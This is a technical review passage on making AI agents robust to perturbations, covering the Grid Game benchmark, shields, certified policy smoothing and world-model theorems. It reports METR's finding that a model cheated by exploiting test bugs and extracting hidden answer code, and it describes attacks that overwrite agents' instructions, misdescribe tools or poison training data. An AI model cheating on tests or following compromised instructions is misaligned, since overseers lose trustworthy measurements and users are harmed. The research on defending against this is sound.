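*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several kinds of change in a test called the Grid Game. The agent must collect three keys and open a door within a limited number of steps, such as 200. It sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it, but it can spend energy to look farther or reveal hidden squares. Some squares follow undisclosed rules and may produce a key, a hazard or nothing.

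The game misreports up to 20 percent of the squares the agent sees and makes up to 10 percent of its moves fail. Hazards spread. Every 25 steps, the reliability and energy cost of actions may change, and every 50 steps the game may move the agent elsewhere. From step 100, the agent's own movements become less reliable and looking around costs more. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid, with these results:

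| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The paper says that success falls as the grid grows, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro did better on the largest grid than on the middle one. Each success rate is based on 50 games, so the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way. Chance could therefore explain these two exceptions and most of the differences among the four stronger models. All five models have newer successors or competitors.

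Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the failures to some agents holding on to early guesses about the hidden rules, spending too much or too little on gathering information, or not adjusting after a change. Qwen3 used up much of its energy trying out squares before it had looked around. In a statistical analysis, agents lost more often when the door was far away or hazards spread quickly, but the analysis correctly predicted only about 60 percent of game results.

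Some disruptions seemed to help. With all other changes switched off, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game relocated it every ten steps, perhaps because this showed it more of the map. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also did better with moderate noise. But each of these figures comes from only five games, so a single win changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

The losses can't all be blamed on the agent. The standard map contains only two keys, and the third has to come from a square with an undisclosed rule or from a hidden square. Even under the right conditions, a rule square produces a key only half the time. Bad luck could therefore defeat a perfect player in some games, although Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call the games solvable. They don't calculate how often this could happen. Also, no one chooses the changes to do the most harm, as an adversary would.

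### What counts as one change to a text?

The changes in the Grid Game are easy to list. Road closures are also easy to count, and each one removes the same road for every agent. Changes to a text are not easy to count, and their effects depend on which model reads the text. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a long irrelevant paragraph may have no effect.

The number of false texts is a poor measure of the harm they do. In the older models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the drift rate was 40.2 percent when one of ten search results was false, 55.8 percent when three were, and 57.9 percent when five were, so the last two added only 2.1 percentage points. Style also mattered, as false results in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the agents 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for results written like rumours.

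The size of an edit may also be a poor guide to how much harm it does. In Xu and colleagues' tests of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the model's success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a whole tool lowered it by only 5.3. This is probably because a missing tool is obvious, whereas an agent can keep using a misdescribed tool without getting an error message. There were 19 edits of each kind, so these drops amount to net losses of about four tasks and one task, respectively.

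Even a strict limit on length leaves too many possibilities to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an adversary who may replace one 100-word search result has about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts to choose from. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still too many for any program to work through the way the attractor computation works through sets of closed roads.

A designer can instead measure the adversary's budget by the number of sources it controls, and let it write anything in those sources. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) does this for systems of several language-model agents, where the budget is the number of agents whose instructions the adversary may overwrite. One language model designs a system, and another looks for the most harmful attack on it. The first model uses the attacks that the second finds to improve the system, and the process repeats.

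A third language model rated safety from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. With one compromised agent, the original systems scored between 1.5 and 3.2 in four settings, such as travel planning and writing code, while the redesigned systems scored between 3.8 and 4.6. The best designs often required one agent to request a risky action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. Most of these systems stayed safe with up to three compromised agents, although their designer had prepared them for only one. Preparing for more could make the systems worse at ordinary work. When the designer allowed for three, the quality rating of the personal assistant's ordinary work fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

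This budget is a whole number, as in the formal games, but "safe" has a weaker meaning. Each safety score is an average over the five most harmful of 25 attempted attacks, and a better search might find a more harmful attack. The agents in the main experiments ran on Llama 3.3, an older model, though the redesigned systems scored about as well or better in most tests with newer models.

### Scored goals and intended goals

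A winning strategy reaches the goal written in the model, which may not be the one the designer intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

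In the reachability game, let F be the set of states in which the agent has done the task as intended, and F′ the set that the test accepts. A strategy that is certain to reach F′ is certain to do the task only if every state in F′ is also in F. Perturbations can make the difference matter more, because if the adversary closes every route to F, the agent may still be able to reach a state that is only in F′ and pass the test without doing the task. To prevent this, the designer has to anticipate such states and either remove them from F′ or forbid the actions that lead to them.

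A score can fail to measure what its designers intended even when nobody games it. In MaMa, a language model rates safety, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 50 runs. A system that gets good safety ratings may still do harm that the model doesn't detect.

In the Grid Game, the designers also wanted agents to finish in few steps, but the prompt said only that actions have costs. GPT-5 mini used the fewest steps on every grid size, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that it had partly inferred this unstated aim. However, they averaged steps over won games only, which makes an agent that wins only the easy games look efficient. GPT-5 mini won fewer games than the other three strong models on the two smaller grids.

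## How can a guarantee be attached to a trained policy?

Attacks and certificates bound a policy's worst-case success rate from opposite sides. If a trained attacker cuts the success rate to 80 percent, the worst case is at most 80 percent. Training a better attacker might reduce that upper bound, but it can't establish a lower bound. A *certificate* is a proved lower bound. If it guarantees 74 percent, no adversary within the stated budget can push the success rate below that, so the true worst case lies between 74 and 80 percent.

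Proving anything about a large neural network directly is difficult, so designers usually change the policy into one that is easier to reason about. One method overrides some of the policy's actions, and another adds noise to its observations. The guarantee applies only to the altered policy, so the designer has to deploy that one.

### Blocking the actions that could lead to disaster

A *shield* is a program that sits between a policy and its environment and lets through only safe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from a rule about what must never happen and an *abstraction*, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do next. The construction has four steps:

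1. Combine the rule and the abstraction into a safety game, in which the adversary chooses how the environment behaves and the agent must never enter an unsafe position.
2. Starting from the unsafe positions, work backwards to find every position from which the adversary can force the agent into one. This is the attractor computation with the players' roles reversed.
3. The remaining positions are the agent's winning region.
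4. While the agent is acting, block every action that would take it out of the winning region.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 positions. The shield stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It has to act this early because the level could rise by 6 litres before the valve could close again.

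The shield protects any policy, however badly trained. The agent starts in the winning region, where every position has at least one action that keeps the agent in the region, and the shield blocks all other actions. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses among the permitted actions. The shield also blocks only what it has to, since for each blocked action the abstraction allows some environment behaviour that would lead to a violation.

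A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions before each choice, or it can check the policy's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary. The second kind works with a policy that is already trained. It must stay on, because a policy that trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

The same scheme handles road closures if each position includes the closures so far. In the four-place map with the extra road from *a* to *b*, suppose an adversary can delete one road at any time. The shield blocks the losing move from *s* to *b* and sends the agent to *a*. At *a*, it also blocks the move to *b* unless the adversary has already deleted a road.

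Staying in the winning region is enough for safety, but on a map with loops the agent might circle there forever without reaching its goal. A deadline solves this problem by making it a safety violation for the agent not to be at the goal when time runs out. The shield then permits a move only if the rank of the next position is no greater than the number of moves left.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that attaching a guarantee can take little work in a small environment. Before training, its program automatically generates the model of a grid world and computes a shield against a pursuer that moves in the worst possible way. This is done only once, and the agent can then learn its task without having to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture.

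### When the model behind the shield is wrong

If the tank's valve wears out and lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. The shield permits opening the valve because its abstraction rules out such an inflow. The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues also counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the shield, since no shield can be expected to handle events its model excludes, so the shield stops blocking actions after such an event. A designer who wants more protection needs to add a fallback, such as shutting the system down when the model fails.

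An incomplete list of perturbations has the same effect. On the four-place map, an adversary who can delete two roads can always stop the agent, but a shield built for one deletion gives no warning of this.

Estimated probabilities are another source of error. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield for environments whose transition probabilities are unknown. They sample each action many times in a simulator, put an interval around each estimated probability, and assume an adversary chooses the worst values within those intervals at every step. The shield keeps the chance of breaking the safety rule below a set limit whatever the adversary chooses, so the guarantee also holds if the environment changes, as long as its transition probabilities stay within the intervals.

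This shield tracks how much risk the agent may still take. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and the agent can choose between a road with a worst-case risk of 4 percent and a shortcut with a worst-case risk of 16 percent. It may not choose the shortcut with certainty, but it may toss a fair coin to decide, because the average risk is then 10 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits all policies that are safe under the worst-case probabilities, and no others.

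They tested the shield in two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pacman, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state and setting the overall confidence at 95 percent. The robust shield kept the agent within the safety limit throughout. A shield built from the most likely probabilities, without intervals, often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when samples were few. With little data the robust shield was overcautious, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the limit. The safety figure rests mainly on the proof, since each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which makes the tests a weak check.

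Sampling can never show that an event is impossible. If a robot slips in none of 1,000 trials, the 95 percent interval still allows a slip probability of up to 0.37 percent. If 1,000 such intervals must all hold with an overall confidence of 95 percent, the limit rises to about 1.05 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows in advance either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. A rare fault that violates this assumption can go unnoticed.

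### Certificates from added noise

Unlike shields, which need a model small enough to solve, *policy smoothing* only requires running the policy many times, so it also works for policies that read raw images. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adversary who alters the agent's observations. Each observation is a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel brightnesses, and the adversary may change each number at each step. Its budget ε limits the total size of these changes over the episode, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares.

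The defence is to add random noise to every number before the policy sees it. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the noisy policy succeeds with probability at least *p* when there is no adversary. Against any adversary with budget ε, its probability of success is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ε/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. If *p* is 0.95, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.645. When ε equals σ, the bound is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74.

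| ε/σ | Guaranteed success if *p* = 0.95 | Guaranteed success if *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 97% |
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |

More noise lowers ε/σ, but it also makes the agent's task harder and so lowers *p*.

An extreme case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose success depends on a single noisy number, and the agent succeeds whenever the noise is below some threshold. If the success probability is *p*, the threshold is σΦ⁻¹(*p*). When an adversary adds ε to the number, the noise must be below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) − ε for the agent to succeed, so the success probability falls to exactly the value in the formula.

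The difficult part is to show that nothing worse can happen, because an adaptive adversary can choose each change after seeing the effects of earlier noise. The altered observations therefore no longer follow a shifted normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues first prove that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random. They then prove that no adaptive adversary can do more harm than the simple one in the extreme case, which spends its whole budget on one number at the first step. Some environment and policy behave like the extreme case, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions about them.

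The noise must be independent at every step and have the same σ for every number. The adversary must choose each change before the agent draws that step's noise. *p* must also be a proper lower bound, not an average from a few trials. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate and reported their results with 95 percent confidence.

If the reward can take several values, the formula applies to the chance of reaching each one. Suppose an agent scores at least one point with probability 0.95 and two points with probability 0.80, for an average of 1.75. With ε equal to σ, the formula guarantees probabilities of at least 0.74 and 0.44, so the guaranteed average is 1.18.

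In Pong and in Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the smoothed policy's certified average score was higher than an ordinary policy's score under an actual attack. The smoothed policy also scored much higher under attack than its certificate guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was too low or the attack too weak. They mainly tested a one-point version of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, and found that the certificates did not scale to a full game.

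The guarantee covers false observations in an otherwise unchanged environment. If a road closes, a motor weakens or the odds of an action succeeding shift, the agent is no longer in the environment where the designer measured *p*, and the bound doesn't apply. Most adversaries in planning problems make changes of this kind.

### Perturbing every step

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the adversary a budget of ε at every step instead of for the whole episode. Over *H* steps, the total size of the perturbation can reach ε√*H*, which replaces ε in the formula. If ε is a tenth of σ and *p* is 0.95, the guarantee is 74 percent for 100 steps but only about 6 percent for 1,000.

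CROP also includes a method that certifies individual actions. It averages the policy's estimate of each action's value over noisy copies of the observation. If the best action is well ahead of the next best, no small change to the observation can reverse their order. With the estimates rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the change must be larger than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(best) − Φ⁻¹(second best)).

With σ = 0.1 and rescaled estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, the adversary must alter the observation by more than 0.064 to change the agent's action.

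For a larger ε, a search program lists the actions the adversary could cause at each step, follows every resulting sequence of events, and finds the lowest total reward. This minimum holds for every run, not just on average, but only if the environment is deterministic. The search can become very large, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give over a million sequences.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to policies trained with nine methods, mainly on Pong and Freeway. For some policies, the certificate equalled the result of an attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so the attack had found the worst case. Other policies did equally well under attack but had very different certificates, so attack results alone could not show which had the better guarantee.

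### Recent certificates and what they cover

Certified rewards from smoothing tend to fall quickly to zero as the adversary's budget grows. One response is to train the policy for a good certificate from the start. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training objective that rewards a wide margin between the best action and the others, similar to the margin CROP uses to certify single actions. A second network learns the task in the usual way, and the first imitates it, which keeps the added term from destabilising training. The resulting policies had up to twice the certified average reward of earlier ones. The method applies to agents that choose from a finite list of actions.

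Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises unreliable rewards:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × total reward)], with β below 0.

With β = −0.1, an even chance of 50 or 100 points is worth about 57 points, although the average is 75. A policy that always earns 70 is better by this measure. The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average reward by solving an optimisation problem.

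Li and colleagues generally obtained higher certificates when they trained the policy to avoid risk, especially for large budgets, even when they certified the ordinary average. Too much risk aversion made the policy overcautious and lowered the certificates again. They present this as the first attempt to improve certificates for such policies rather than only compute them, but CAMP had already done so in 2025.

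Certificates for changed dynamics are rarer and need stronger assumptions. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) bounds how much a learned controller can lose when the real environment differs from the one in training. The bound holds with high probability and is practical to compute for linear systems whose rules don't change over time. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) bounds a policy's value under perturbed dynamics, assuming that the estimated value never changes abruptly between similar states. That assumption fails where a small difference in state separates success from disaster, such as at the edge of a cliff.

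| Method | What the adversary may change | What the certificate guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Anything the abstraction allows | Safety in every run | The abstraction leaves nothing out |
| Robust shield (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | Transition probabilities, within intervals | A limit on the chance of a violation | The intervals contain the true probabilities |
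| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | Observations, up to a total size | Average reward or chance of success | The environment itself is unchanged |
| CROP's search (Wu and colleagues) | Observations, up to a size per step | Reward in every run | The environment is deterministic |
| Herceg and Antunes | The distribution of environments | A limit on lost performance, with high probability | Practical for linear systems |

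The adversary may also alter the data used to train the policy. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) certifies the policy's reward, provided the adversary altered only a limited part of that data.

Some recent work uses similar language for weaker results. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs a policy under many levels of random noise in its observations and actions, and certifies statistically where it performs well enough. This is useful if the noise in the real environment is also random, but an adversary would choose the worst disturbance. *RobustRLlib* (2026) compares 20 training algorithms under 220 perturbed settings. The 14 designed for robustness scored higher on average than the six standard ones at every level of change, but both groups did worse as the changes grew. These scores were measured at particular settings and don't bound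 performance between them.

### Does a broad guarantee require a model of the world?

Each of these certificates covers one task and one kind of perturbation. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jon Richens and co-authors argue that a policy that copes with many goals in many altered environments would contain a model of the environment, even if its designer never gave it one. Their reason is that anyone could reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the policy's choices.

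The theorem applies to agents that accept many different goals, including long ones, and have bounded regret, meaning their chance of success is always at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must always be able to return to a state it has left.

The proof centers on questioning the agent through its choices. Suppose a robot tries to cross a stream, and the questioner doesn't know its probability of success. The robot must first press one of two buttons and then make 100 attempts. If it presses the left button, its goal is to succeed at most *k* times; if it presses the right, its goal is to succeed more than *k* times. The questioner repeats this with different values of *k* and notes the value at which the robot switches from right to left.

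If the true probability is 90 percent, the left button is the right choice with these chances:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes |
|---|---|
| 88 | 29.7% |
| 89 | 41.7% |
| 90 | 54.9% |
| 91 | 67.9% |

A perfect agent switches at 90, which reveals the probability. Now suppose the agent doesn't choose at random and is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success. It must still press the right button whenever the left one's chance of success is below a third, and the left button whenever that chance is above two thirds. It therefore switches at 89, 90 or 91, and the questioner's estimate is off by at most one percentage point. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

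The goals must be long because, with a single attempt instead of 100, the agent's choice would show only whether success was more likely than failure. An agent that is good only at short tasks may therefore encode very little about its environment.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns changes to the environment instead of changes of goal. They define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every possible shift in the environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. The agent is *robustly capable* if each of those policies is optimal. In one example, a program that answers questions about the weather learns that a wind gauge has jammed. A robustly capable program stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from its other measurements.

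Here too, the point at which the agent switches its choice reveals a probability. Suppose a ford is passable 45 percent of the time, and a bridge is open with an unknown probability. The questioner tells the agent that someone will close the bridge with probability *m*, independently of its usual condition, and raises *m* until the agent chooses the ford. If it switches at *m* = 0.5, the bridge must normally be open 90 percent of the time, because halving that gives the ford's 45 percent. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires competence under a wide range of such shifts, and it covers only decisions that affect the agent's reward without changing the rest of the environment, which excludes most planning problems.

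One objection is that "contains a world model" suggests more than the theorems prove. They show that the agent's behaviour determines the transition probabilities, which would also be true of an enormous table listing what to do for every goal. They don't show that a neural network has an internal part that represents the environment, or that the network uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many kinds of system, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. On this broad reading the conclusion is less surprising, although the method for extracting the probabilities still works.

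The assumptions also limit which agents the theorems apply to. Few tests measure competence at goals such as "succeed at most 89 times", and the language-model agents that failed after one altered input are far from being competent under every shift. The argument above does not cover agents that see only part of the state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to them.

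The theorems assume that probabilities stay fixed or change in ways the agent knows about, which is their most important difference from planning against an adversary. To win against an adversary, the agent needs to know what could happen, but not how often. In the earlier bridge-and-tunnel example, the agent could guarantee the best result by taking the tunnel, without knowing how often the adversary made the bridge less reliable.

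The policy still needs some information about its environment. On the four-place map, an agent facing one deletion must go to *a* first if the extra road runs from *a* to *b*, and to *b* first if it runs from *b* to *a*. A policy can win on both maps only if it can tell them apart, by observing the road or receiving a description of the map. The same is true of any two environments that require different first moves, so the more environments a guarantee covers, the more such differences the policy has to detect.

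A model is necessary in this sense but not sufficient. KataGo searches ahead using the exact rules of Go, yet trained adversaries still beat it.

If an agent is as competent as the theorem requires, a designer could extract its model and use it to build a shield. Asking the agent to describe its model would be less reliable, because Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that an agent reports its beliefs honestly. Reading the model from the agent's choices avoids this problem only while the agent is actually pursuing the goals it is given. The extracted probabilities would contain errors, so the shield would need intervals around them, as it does when the probabilities come from samples.
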